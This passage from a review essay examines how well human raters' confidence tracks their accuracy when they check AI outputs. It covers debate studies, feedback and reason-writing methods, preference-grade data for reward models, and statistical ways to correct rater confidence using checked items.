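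In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They asked non-experts about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again.

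| Procedure | Confidence before | Confidence after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 57.4 | 73.4 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 58.2 | 67.9 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The single adviser made people much more confident but no more accurate. The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 73 doesn't mean a 73% chance of being right, but the ratings can still be compared because people used the same scale both times. The evidence that debate leads to better verdicts is weaker. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 80 and 90 people, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

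Judges' confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were correct. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, Carro and colleagues found that 61% of judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. An overseer could use such ratings to pick out verdicts that are more likely to be correct.

In earlier debate experiments from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who gave probabilities between 90% and 100% were also overconfident, regardless of whether they had heard people or AIs, or one side or both. At lower probabilities, judges who had heard two people debate tended to be underconfident, while those who had heard one person were overconfident. But the 21 judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) were slightly more confident after debates than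 after hearing a single adviser.

### Help that stopped helping

A persuasive explanation can also make verdicts less accurate. Jain and colleagues tested this with the 280 sentences for which their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its work, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning or verdict.

Raters without help were right 67.3% of the time, and those who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only kind of help that reliably raised accuracy. When the AI's verdict on a sentence was correct, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did not lower accuracy.

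Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. But it made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, so overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Other raters, who saw the AI argue for both verdicts, did no better than unaided raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

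The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Without help, they were now right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations no longer made a reliable difference to their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

Practice is the most likely reason for the change, but the researchers didn't assign people to practise, so the better raters may instead have been more likely to return. Either way, an overseer can't assume that help tested on beginners will still work for experienced raters.

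None of this shows whether the help made raters overconfident. Raters could mark their confidence on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely confident", but Jain and colleagues didn't use these ratings in their analysis.

### When the AI is usually right

Real AI systems are right more often than the advisers in debate experiments, and raters know this. Recchia and colleagues therefore told people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three-quarters of the questions.

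In the first study, each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, below the AI's own 75%. After the conversation, they multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about 4.5 when it was right, and more than doubled them when it was wrong.

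Half of the participants first read arguments from the AI for both answers. They moved less towards the AI's answer, and they did better than the others on questions it had got wrong. Yet their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. (These scores probably add up the errors for both possible answers, so that 50% throughout would score 0.5. On the usual scale they would be too high for people who were right about 70% of the time.)

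Recchia and colleagues explain that the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group that hadn't read the arguments trusted the AI more, and in this experiment that trust was usually justified. They warn that the result might not hold where the AI is right less often. A rater who trusts an AI too readily can therefore look well calibrated as long as the AI makes few mistakes.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They ended up right about 74% of the time, close to GPT-4's 75%. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong.

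Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that participants who found support for any of GPT-4's claims also became more confident in its conclusion. But the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which web pages mislead people. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer and were right 73% of the time. Testing more people this way could show whether they become just as sure of the same wrong answers when no AI has suggested them.

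The AI's accuracy was the same for everyone in each study, so the results don't show how much of people's confidence came from knowing that it was usually right. A calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a rater catches 70% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones, however common errors are:

| AI answers that are right | "Correct" verdicts that are right | "Incorrect" verdicts that are right | All verdicts that are right |
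|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 98% | 27% | 89% |

If this rater always reports 82% confidence, they are well calibrated when the AI is right 60% of the time. When the AI is right 95% of the time, they are underconfident by seven points overall. But only 27% of their "incorrect" verdicts are then right, so their confidence in those verdicts is 55 points too high. The overall score doesn't show this because the rater gives so few "incorrect" verdicts.

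Current models make far fewer mistakes than those in most of these experiments, so much of today's rating work is probably closer to the bottom row. Raters who know how rare errors are could be less sure of their "incorrect" verdicts, though the people in Tversky and Griffin's coin experiments adjusted too little for this kind of information.

### The AI's own confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the AI sounded. It began each explanation by saying it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the answer. People's confidence fell clearly with each step down for all three models.

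The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects that confidence, they then looked only at the cases where the phrase happened to match it. In those cases, the area under the ROC curve for judgments of GPT-3.5 was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for its ordinary explanations, and the calibration error fell from 26 points to 15. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the definition of a match that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the definitions they tried, the figures were 0.65 and 20 points, still better than for the ordinary explanations.

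People therefore respond to an AI's statements of confidence, and informative statements help them. An AI that sounds sure of its wrong answers could mislead them just as easily. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were most overconfident on hard tasks. Raters who take their confidence from models like these will be most misled on the items where mistakes are most common.

An AI's confidence may affect how sure people are of judgments they make alone. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI and then another 40 alone, rating their confidence from 51% to 100%. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its mean confidence was also about 80%.

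While people worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer afterwards. They gave their own confidence in each case before seeing the AI's, so they couldn't have copied it, but they seem to have picked up a general sense of how confident to be. On their own, people were right only about 64% of the time. The shift made calibration worse for most of them because 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it took their confidence further from their accuracy. The shift was smaller among people who learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

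This is weaker evidence than the experiment on wording. Everyone worked with the same AI, so people's confidence might have drifted in that direction with practice alone. Li and colleagues could have tested this by giving some people an AI that was typically 60% confident. Predicting incomes is also quite different from checking an AI's answer.

Seeing that an AI has low confidence doesn't necessarily make people cautious. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on all 280 difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' study. Raters who saw its full reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong, whether or not they also saw its confidence.

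## Whether warnings, rewards, reasons and frequency formats improve confidence

In 1982, Baruch Fischhoff reviewed psychologists' attempts to bring people's confidence in single answers closer to their accuracy. He judged these attempts, which included warnings, rewards, clearer instructions and better response scales, "relatively ineffective". Some later methods have worked better, mainly ones that make people do extra work on each answer or show them how often they were right.

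### Warnings and rewards

In the first Konstanz experiment, half of the students read a warning to keep in mind that most earlier studies had found "a systematic tendency to overestimate one's knowledge". Gigerenzer and colleagues found no reliable difference between these students and the others at any of the seven steps of the confidence scale.

The warning didn't specify how large the error might be or which answers it affected, so a student who took it seriously could only have lowered every confidence rating. That would have made calibration worse on the city questions, where confidence was already accurate on average. A general warning to raters carries the same risk unless the overseer knows they are overconfident on the current task.

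Half of the students could also win 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance in their group. The prize raised confidence by 3.6 points on average but didn't raise accuracy. The increase came from students who hadn't read the warning. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that they never defined "best performance". Students who had read the warning could guess that the prize was for avoiding overconfidence, while the others may have tried to get more answers right, and the effort seems to have made them surer. The researchers admit that their theory can't explain this increase.

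A bonus for correct verdicts could have the same effect on raters. To reward honest confidence, an overseer would have to pay according to something like the Brier score. Even a reward for the right thing may be too small, as the bonus that Fernandes and colleagues offered perhaps was. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know even when they are rewarded for accuracy.

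Betting is another way to tie money to confidence. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 241 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Before stating their confidence, the 67 people in one group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth a dollar. This group made more accurate predictions than a control group, but its calibration was not reliably better.

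Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins were worth too little, since the largest possible bet was five cents. The rules were also a poor test of confidence. A correct prediction won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it, so anyone who wanted to win as much as possible should have staked all ten coins on every prediction they thought more likely right than wrong, whether they were 55% or 95% sure.

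### Writing down reasons

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, mention experiments in which people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain. They were still willing to risk money on those answers, which suggests that their overconfidence didn't come only from carelessness with numbers. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look mainly for reasons that support the answer they prefer. If so, making them write down opposing reasons should reduce their overconfidence.

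In the first experiment, 68 volunteers answered ten two-choice questions in the usual way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength, which took about three minutes per question. Calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers given 90% confidence or higher. Confidence fell and accuracy rose, so part of the improvement came from more accurate answers.

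In the second experiment, which used a quicker method, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference. Writing an opposing reason improved calibration by a small but statistically significant amount, and writing one of each improved it slightly, though this could have been due to chance. The overconfidence score fell by only two points with an opposing reason and one point with both, and neither fall was significant.

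Koriat and colleagues concluded that people neglect evidence against their answers. If so, writing a supporting reason changes nothing because people already think of one. Many participants found it hard to think of an opposing reason, and the researchers dropped 11 people from the group asked for opposing reasons because they wrote mostly supporting ones. The improvement in calibration stayed significant with those people included. In the group that wrote both kinds, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one, which may be why writing both improved calibration less.

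Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the second experiment differently. In their theory, a person who has chosen an answer has already found one cue that supports it. When asked for a reason against the answer, the person looks for the next usable cue. If that cue opposes the answer, the search ends and confidence falls. If it supports the answer, the person has to keep looking, and by the time they find an opposing cue they have at least two supporting ones, so confidence rises. If both outcomes are equally likely, average confidence should hardly change. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1982 replication by Fischhoff and MacGregor that found no effect.

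This argument accounts for the small effect in the second experiment only if the rises and falls are about the same size, which the theory doesn't establish. It also doesn't explain the larger improvement in the first experiment. Koriat and colleagues can explain both, but their results have been hard to repeat. In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) suggest one reason: people don't store knowledge as lists of points for and against an answer, and someone who struggles to find a point against their favourite answer may take the difficulty as a sign that it is right.

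Sieck and colleagues think that people settle early on the more familiar answer, work out why it would be true, and hardly consider the other one. Their remedy is to make people consider each answer on its own. In their first experiment, 184 students took a 30-question test on personal finance. Some chose an answer and gave their confidence in the usual way. Others judged each of the two answers separately, as if they had seen only that one, and gave the probability that it was true. These two figures didn't have to add up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled them:

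confidence in A = C(A) / [C(A) + C(B)]

where C(A) and C(B) are the probabilities the student gave to each answer. A student who gave 90% to one answer and 40% to the other would have a final confidence of 69%. Separate judgments reduced both confidence and overconfidence. Confidence also responded more to whether the wrong answer was a plausible one, so the method did more than lower every figure by the same amount.

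In the second experiment, with 141 students, one group also had to assume that each answer was true and type an explanation. Overconfidence fell further, and on part of the test these students became underconfident. This method could therefore make raters who are already well calibrated too cautious.

Ma and colleagues tried something similar with 57 of their participants, who had to say, before giving their confidence, which features of the profile favoured the opposite prediction and what the most likely reason would be if they were wrong. They were more accurate and better calibrated than the control group. They also found the task more complex and mentally demanding, which matters for a rater with hundreds of outputs to check. They rated their own confidence as less appropriate than the control group rated theirs, even though it was more accurate, so raters' opinions are a poor guide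 to which method works.

For a rater, the equivalent would be to explain how an answer could be right and how it could be wrong before giving a confidence figure. Having an AI write both explanations may not work as well, since people who read such arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study had worse Brier scores.

### Spreading probability over every outcome

Another approach is to have people divide 100% among all the possible outcomes instead of giving one figure. This might remind them of outcomes they would otherwise ignore. Haran and colleagues reported in 2010 that it reduced overconfidence. The 90% ranges they calculated from these answers were wider than the ranges other people gave directly, and contained the true value more often.

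In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons point out that the form itself could widen the ranges. Suppose someone is sure that a percentage lies between 61 and 80, but the form has ten boxes covering 0 to 100. If they feel obliged to put 2% in each of the eight boxes they consider impossible, and split the rest between the other two, the middle 90% of their answer will run from about 25 to 80, making them look much less confident than they are.

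To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one of their studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in a coming game. Some then divided 100% among eight ranges of points, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. All of them rated their confidence that their prediction would be within five points of the result, estimated the probability that it would be, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet that could win them 40 cents.

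Hu and Simmons expected that assigning probabilities to outcomes would make people less confident. Across ten studies, with predictions about sports and about other people's preferences, it usually made them more confident and sometimes had no effect. The result didn't depend on whether people made their prediction before or after assigning the probabilities. Several changes meant to lower people's confidence failed or backfired. Hu and Simmons conclude that the exercise tends to reinforce what people already believe.

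The first experiment by Sieck and colleagues fits this. Students who divided 100% between two answers without first choosing one were more confident, on average, than those who chose an answer and then rated their confidence in it. The method that reduced overconfidence had students judge each answer separately, without requiring the ratings to add up to 100%.

The format can still help an overseer who wants a range for some quantity. The evidence from Haran and colleagues suggests that a range calculated this way will contain the true value more often, even if the boxes themselves make it wider. With five fact-checking labels, the format would also show which other label a rater had considered. But an overseer shouldn't expect it to reduce overconfidence in the rater's chosen label.

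### Natural frequencies

A rater can also be too sure of a verdict because they forget how rare errors are. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argue that people make this kind of mistake partly because they are given percentages. In one example, 1% of women screened at age forty have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but in an earlier study 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

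The answer is easier to find from counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. Counts like these, which come from a single group of cases in their usual proportions, are called *natural frequencies*.

A rater's work can be described in the same way. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A rater flags 40 of the wrong ones as errors, but also flags 95 of the 950 good ones. In percentages, 5% of outputs are wrong, and the rater flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the good ones. The share of flags that are right is

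(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

With natural frequencies it is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

This rater catches four out of five errors and so might feel 80% sure of each flag, but only about 30% of the flags are right. The second calculation doesn't need the overall error rate because the counts already reflect it.

This works only if the counts come from the ordinary mix of outputs. If the overseer tests the same rater on 100 wrong outputs and 100 good ones, the rater will flag about 80 of the wrong ones and 10 of the good ones, so 89% of the flags will be right. A rater who relied on that figure in ordinary work would be almost 60 percentage points too confident in each flag.

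Gigerenzer and Hoffrage analysed several thousand solutions to problems of this kind from people without statistical training. When the problems used frequencies, people reached up to 50% of their answers by a method equivalent to Bayes' rule, without being taught it.

Telling a rater "40 of your last 135 flags were right" gives them a natural frequency, which requires someone to first count the rater's mistakes on checked items. Asking "How many of your last 135 flags were right?" makes the rater estimate the total instead. The success of natural frequencies is no evidence that this estimate will be accurate. In a study by Brenner and colleagues, students were just as overconfident when they estimated frequencies as when they judged individuals.

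Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested how people reason about written problems, not their confidence in their own verdicts. A rater who knows that 30% of their flags are right may still think the current flag is an exception, much as the Konstanz students felt certain of each answer while expecting some of their answers to be wrong. Sometimes the rater has good reason to think so. For example, a rater who has found the correct date in a reliable source should be far more than 30% sure that the AI's date is wrong.

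### Feedback

Feedback on past answers has a better record than warnings, though its effects can be narrow. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they had been. Their calibration improved, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. But the improvement didn't carry over to questions with different content, even on the same confidence scale. Koriat and colleagues think people had mostly learned to adjust the numbers they reported. Raters might therefore need only one good round of feedback for each new kind of work.

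Sieck and colleagues cite an experiment by Arkes and others (1987) in which people who saw their results on a few especially hard questions at the start of a test were less overconfident on the rest. If the later questions are easy, this feedback could make people underconfident.

In Ma and colleagues' comparison, 55 people made 20 practice predictions. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. They also saw their average confidence compared with their accuracy, and a chart of how often they had been right at each confidence level. On the next 20 predictions, without feedback, they were better calibrated than the control group. Unlike the people who had to consider the opposite prediction, they didn't find the task more demanding.

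However, the people who received feedback saw 20 profiles with the right answers that the control group did not see. Their accuracy also improved, so they may simply have learned more about who earns over $50,000. Giving the control group the same profiles and answers, without any comment on their confidence, would have separated the effect of this extra practice from the effect of feedback on confidence.

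*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on how people use an AI assistant, and its results might seem to show that feedback doesn't work. In the trial, 704 people in the United Kingdom practised fractions, most of them with an assistant. Some received comments on how they had used it, some earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help, and some had both. Everyone then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without help, and rated their confidence after solving each one.

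Every group underestimated its score, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 problems out of six. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in this error or in discrimination, where the average area under the ROC curve was between 0.70 and 0.76. But the comments roughly halved the odds that a person would ask the assistant for a complete answer, and people who received them did better on the test.

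The trial didn't give people feedback on their confidence, so it provides little evidence about whether such feedback helps. The researchers instructed the AI that wrote the comments never to mention whether an answer was right, and people earned points for working alone, not for judging themselves accurately. Everyone, including the control group, saw the correct solution after each practice problem. The trial suggests that making people think about how they use AI won't by itself improve their judgment of how well they are doing. But with about 140 people in each group, it could have missed a difference of around six percentage points in their predictions.

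Better calibration may also fail to prevent some mistakes. In a further study, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the same kind of feedback on their confidence before they made predictions with advice from an AI, and compared them with 60 people who received none. The AI showed its own confidence, which was well calibrated. When people disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback more often chose the answer given with more confidence. They rejected fewer of the AI's correct suggestions and made more accurate final decisions, but they were no better at avoiding its mistakes, which matters more for a rater whose main job is to catch an AI's errors.

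## What to ask raters and how to correct their answers

To find the wrong verdicts in a batch, an overseer has to ask for the rater's confidence in each one, because only item confidence ranks the verdicts for a second look. If the overseer just wants to know how many are wrong, they can ask for a total estimate, which takes the rater a few seconds. A category estimate is a little more informative, because a rater who thinks that 85% of their "90%" verdicts are right has suggested how far to lower those figures.

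All of these answers are opinions, and only checked items measure accuracy. With enough checked items, an overseer can calculate the error rate without the rater's estimate. The rater's confidence in each verdict is still useful, because checked items don't show which unchecked verdicts are doubtful.

The overseer may also want to know how often the AI is right, which is a different question from how often the rater is. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use this formula for AI models that act as judges, and it works in the same way for people:

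share of AI answers that are right = (m − f) / (s − f)

The estimated share of AI answers that are right is (m − f)/(s − f), where m is the share of all answers that the rater marks "correct", s is the share of right answers marked "correct", and f is the share of wrong answers marked "correct". Suppose checked items show that s is 90% and f is 30%. If the rater marks 81% of a large batch "correct", the AI was right about 85% of the time. This estimate does not use the rater's confidence.

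### What rating programmes ask now

Many programmes ask raters how much better one reply is than another, which isn't the same as asking how sure they are. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA released for training reward models. A reward model scores replies, and developers then train another AI model to write replies that score well. Three to five annotators compared each pair of replies, each marking one reply as "slightly better", "better" or "much better".

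The guidelines define these grades by the gap in quality. "Much better" requires a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale of helpfulness, and "slightly better" allows at most one. An annotator can be certain of a small difference, for example when two replies differ only in layout, or know that the gap is large without knowing which reply is better. If two replies name different winners of a football match and the annotator can't find out who won, one reply is much better, but the annotator can't record on the form that they don't know which. The guidelines also tell annotators to slightly prefer the shorter reply when they think the two are tied, so "slightly better" can mean a small but clear advantage or none at all.

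Disagreement between annotators would give some idea of how certain a preference is, but the processing removes much of it. Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations closest to each other, average them and round the result. Suppose five annotators score a pair 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, where positive numbers favour the second reply. The three closest are 3, 2 and 2, so the pair enters the data as a 2 ("better"), although two of the five annotators preferred the first reply.

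Developers usually train a reward model by making this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

In this formula, g is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score, and σ(g) is the model's probability that a person would prefer it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to use the grades. Some developers subtract a margin from g, such as 3 for the strongest grade and 0 for the weakest, so that training pushes the scores further apart. Others multiply the loss by 1, 2 or 3. A few treat the grades as probabilities, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and train the model to predict them.

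NVIDIA's researchers multiply the loss by a larger number when annotators state a stronger preference. If the model scores the rejected reply one point higher than the preferred reply, the loss is 1.31 when annotators called the preferred reply slightly better and 3.94 when they called it much better. This may help because, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotation errors are more common among slight preferences.

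*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI replies after three days. They chose the same reply again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it much better (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures also measure consistency rather than accuracy, and Koriat's experiments showed that people can be very consistent about a wrong answer. Still, if people change about a quarter of their strong preferences within three days, a probability of 0.95 for the strongest grade is probably too high.

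Afsharrad and colleagues call such numbers arbitrary and instead use the annotations to estimate the gap in scores that corresponds to each grade. These estimates show how annotators use the words, but they can't show how often the annotators are right, because the method doesn't compare their judgments with known correct answers.

Different groups of annotators may also use the same words differently. In NVIDIA's data, annotators from one company graded general, science and coding tasks, and their combined grades cluster around "better". Annotators from another company graded tasks in other languages, and their grades cluster around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train people differently, or that the tasks in other languages were easier. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a method that compares the strength of preferences only within one annotator's work, so annotators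 don't all have to mean the same thing by "clear" or "slight". The researchers also tried response time in place of stated strength, but it worked poorly, perhaps because annotators had spent part of the time on other questions about each pair.

Some programmes ask for confidence directly but make little use of it. Jain and colleagues left their four-point confidence ratings out of the analysis. *ProactBench* (2026) asked raters for a verdict (pass, partial or fail), a short reason, and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, to help check an AI judge. None of the study's three preregistered main measures uses the confidence ratings.

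### An example with 200 verdicts

Suppose a rater gives 200 verdicts at four levels of confidence and then estimates that 140 of them, or 70%, were right. In this invented example, the overseer later learns the right answers:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Proportion right | Confidence minus 12.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 87.75% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 77.75% |
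| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 62.75% |
| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 42.75% |
| All | 200 | 153 | 76.5% | 70% |

The rater's mean confidence of 82.25% implies about 36 wrong verdicts, and the total estimate implies 60. The real number is 47, so the total estimate overstates the errors by slightly more than mean confidence understates them.

An overseer who trusted the total might subtract 12.25 points from every confidence figure to bring the average to 70%. The resulting figures, shown in the last column, are too low at every level. The problem is worst for the 55% verdicts, because their new figure of 42.75% means that a verdict is more likely wrong than right. If the overseer therefore reversed all 40 of them, 16 wrong verdicts would become right and 24 right ones would become wrong. The subtraction also makes the Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.174 to 0.175.

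If the overseer instead replaces each confidence figure with the proportion of verdicts that were right at that level, the average is correct and the Brier score improves to 0.1675. The order of the verdicts doesn't change, so the area under the ROC curve stays at 0.67.

The average of mean confidence and the total estimate is 76%, which is almost exactly right, but only because the errors in this invented example nearly cancel out. For the people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT, both figures were far too high, so the average would have been far too high as well.

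The rater's original figures are good enough for choosing which verdicts to recheck first. The 40 verdicts marked 55% contain 16 errors, while 40 picked at random would contain nine or ten. The correction matters when the overseer has to decide when to stop rechecking. Suppose missing an error is 20 times as bad as having to do a recheck, so that a recheck is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. The rater's figures imply that the 60 verdicts marked 100% have no chance of being wrong, so the overseer would skip them. The corrected figure gives each a 10% chance of being wrong, so the overseer should recheck them too, and would find six errors.

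### Fitting the correction from checked items

In practice, the overseer can check only a sample of the rater's verdicts. The overseer groups the checked verdicts by stated confidence and calculates the proportion that were right at each level. From then on, the overseer reads "90%" as the proportion of checked 90% verdicts that were right. Statisticians call this histogram binning. The rater doesn't have to learn or change anything.

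The main cost is the number of checked items. If a rater gets a proportion a of n checked items right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 11 percentage points either way with 50 checked items and 4 points with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The rater in the example is overconfident by 5.75 points. With 50 checked items, the margin of error on the overconfidence score would be about 11 points, so the overseer couldn't tell whether this rater was overconfident. Even with 200 items, the margin would be about as large as the rater's overconfidence.

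Measuring each confidence level separately takes more checked items. Fifty items spread over four levels leave 12 or 13 at each, with a margin of error of around 22 points. Suppose the overseer checks 12 of the rater's "90%" verdicts and 12 of the "75%" verdicts, and the true proportions right are 80% and 70%. About one time in five, the "75%" verdicts will look more accurate in the sample, and a correction based on it would reverse a ranking that was correct.

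Merging neighbouring levels or fitting a straight line is therefore safer when few items have been checked. For this rater, a line that turns 55% into 60% and 100% into 90% also turns 75% into 73% and 90% into 83%. The two middle figures are about three points too high, but the line needs only two estimates instead of four and keeps the levels in order as long as it slopes upwards.

Pooling several raters' answers gives more checked items at each confidence level, but it hides differences in how people use the scale. Juslin and colleagues point out that such differences can produce a hard-easy effect by themselves. One compromise is to fit a single curve to everyone's verdicts and then move it up or down for each rater who has enough checked items.

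Checked items can also reveal careless work, which confidence ratings may not. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator who judges some items carefully and the rest, in effect, by coin toss. If a rater is careful with 80% of the items and gets 90% of those right, then 82% of all the verdicts will be right. Checked items can correct for carelessness only if the rater can't recognise them. A rater who recognised them would probably take more care over them, and the corrected confidence would then be too high.

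How should the overseer spread the checks across the levels of confidence? Choi and colleagues studied this with AI models' confidence in their own answers, but the statistics apply equally to people. They grouped a model's answers to 8,000 exam questions by stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group, and weighted each group's accuracy by its share of all the answers:

estimated accuracy = Σ πⱼaⱼ

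where πⱼ is the share of answers in group j and aⱼ is the proportion right among the checked ones. The estimate is sound even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the confidence serves only to sort the answers. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 points when they checked the same fraction of every group and 4.6 points when they checked the same number from each. The groups were of very unequal size, so equal numbers wasted checks on groups that hardly affected the total.

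The four groups in the example are similar in size, so the choice would make almost no difference for overall accuracy. An overseer who wants a correction at every confidence level has a reason to check equal numbers of answers at each one, since a rarely used level would otherwise get only a few checks.

Rechecking doubtful verdicts also produces known answers, but their error rate doesn't represent the whole batch. If the overseer in the example rechecks the 90 verdicts marked 75% or 55%, 31 turn out to be wrong, an error rate of 34%, while the rate for the whole batch is 23.5%. Weighting can't correct this difference if nobody has checked the confident verdicts. Choi and colleagues show how to work out what can be concluded from such a partial check alone. Here the accuracy of the whole batch could be anywhere from 29.5%, if the other 110 verdicts were all wrong, to 84.5%, if they were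 all right. The overseer needs to check at least a few of the confident verdicts at random.

Using an AI judge may not save human labels, because people still have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels this would take with the number needed to check the answers directly. On text questions, using a judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with the model it was judging. On questions with images, it saved none. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking directly. Because GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, a judge could reach 84% accuracy while being poor at spotting wrong answers. The comparison also leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on, so it understates the effort of using one.

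Good answer keys are expensive. For each sentence in their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues took the majority view of three people specially trained in fact-checking. At that standard, 400 items would require 1,200 expert ratings.

### Why the checked items must come from the same queue

A correction that works on ordinary outputs can fail badly on a queue of hard ones. Suppose a rater marks 100 verdicts "90%" over a month of ordinary work. Eighty concern plain items, and the rater gets 72 of them right. The other 20 concern deceptive items, which look the same to the rater, who gets only 8 right. The rater is right on 80 of the 100, so the overseer learns to read "90%" as 80%, even though the rater is right on only 40% of the deceptive items.

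The developer then installs a filter that passes on all of the deceptive items but only a quarter of the plain ones, so the queue now contains 20 of each. The rater still marks them "90%" and gets 8 of the deceptive items and 18 of the plain ones right, or 26 out of 40 (65%). The correction still gives 80%, which is 15 points too high. A correction fitted on the filtered queue would instead understate the rater's accuracy in ordinary work.

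Jain and colleagues found a real drop in accuracy like the invented one in this example. Their raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6% of all the sentences and on 71.3% of those where the AI fact-checker had low confidence. After a correction fitted on the full set, confidence would have been about nine points too high on these harder sentences, unless the raters had noticed the difficulty and lowered their confidence.

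All four explanations of overconfidence imply that the checked items should come from the queue itself. For Gigerenzer and colleagues, a filter changes how often a rater's usual cues succeed. For Griffin and Tversky, the answers in a filtered queue look as convincing as before but deserve less trust. In Koriat's model, the filter increases the share of items on which most considerations favour the wrong verdict. On the statistical account, a rater who can't see how hard an item is will report a confidence level that suits the mix of easy and hard items they are used to.

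The overseer should therefore draw items at random from the queue, let the raters judge them like any others, and have experts settle the right answers. Reusing old items with agreed answers is easier, but if the overseer keeps only items on which experts agree, raters will probably look more accurate than they are. A similar effect appears in *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), where GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. One version's labels matched the human labels on 69.6% of all the questions, and the same labels matched on 79.0% of the questions on which all eight versions agreed.

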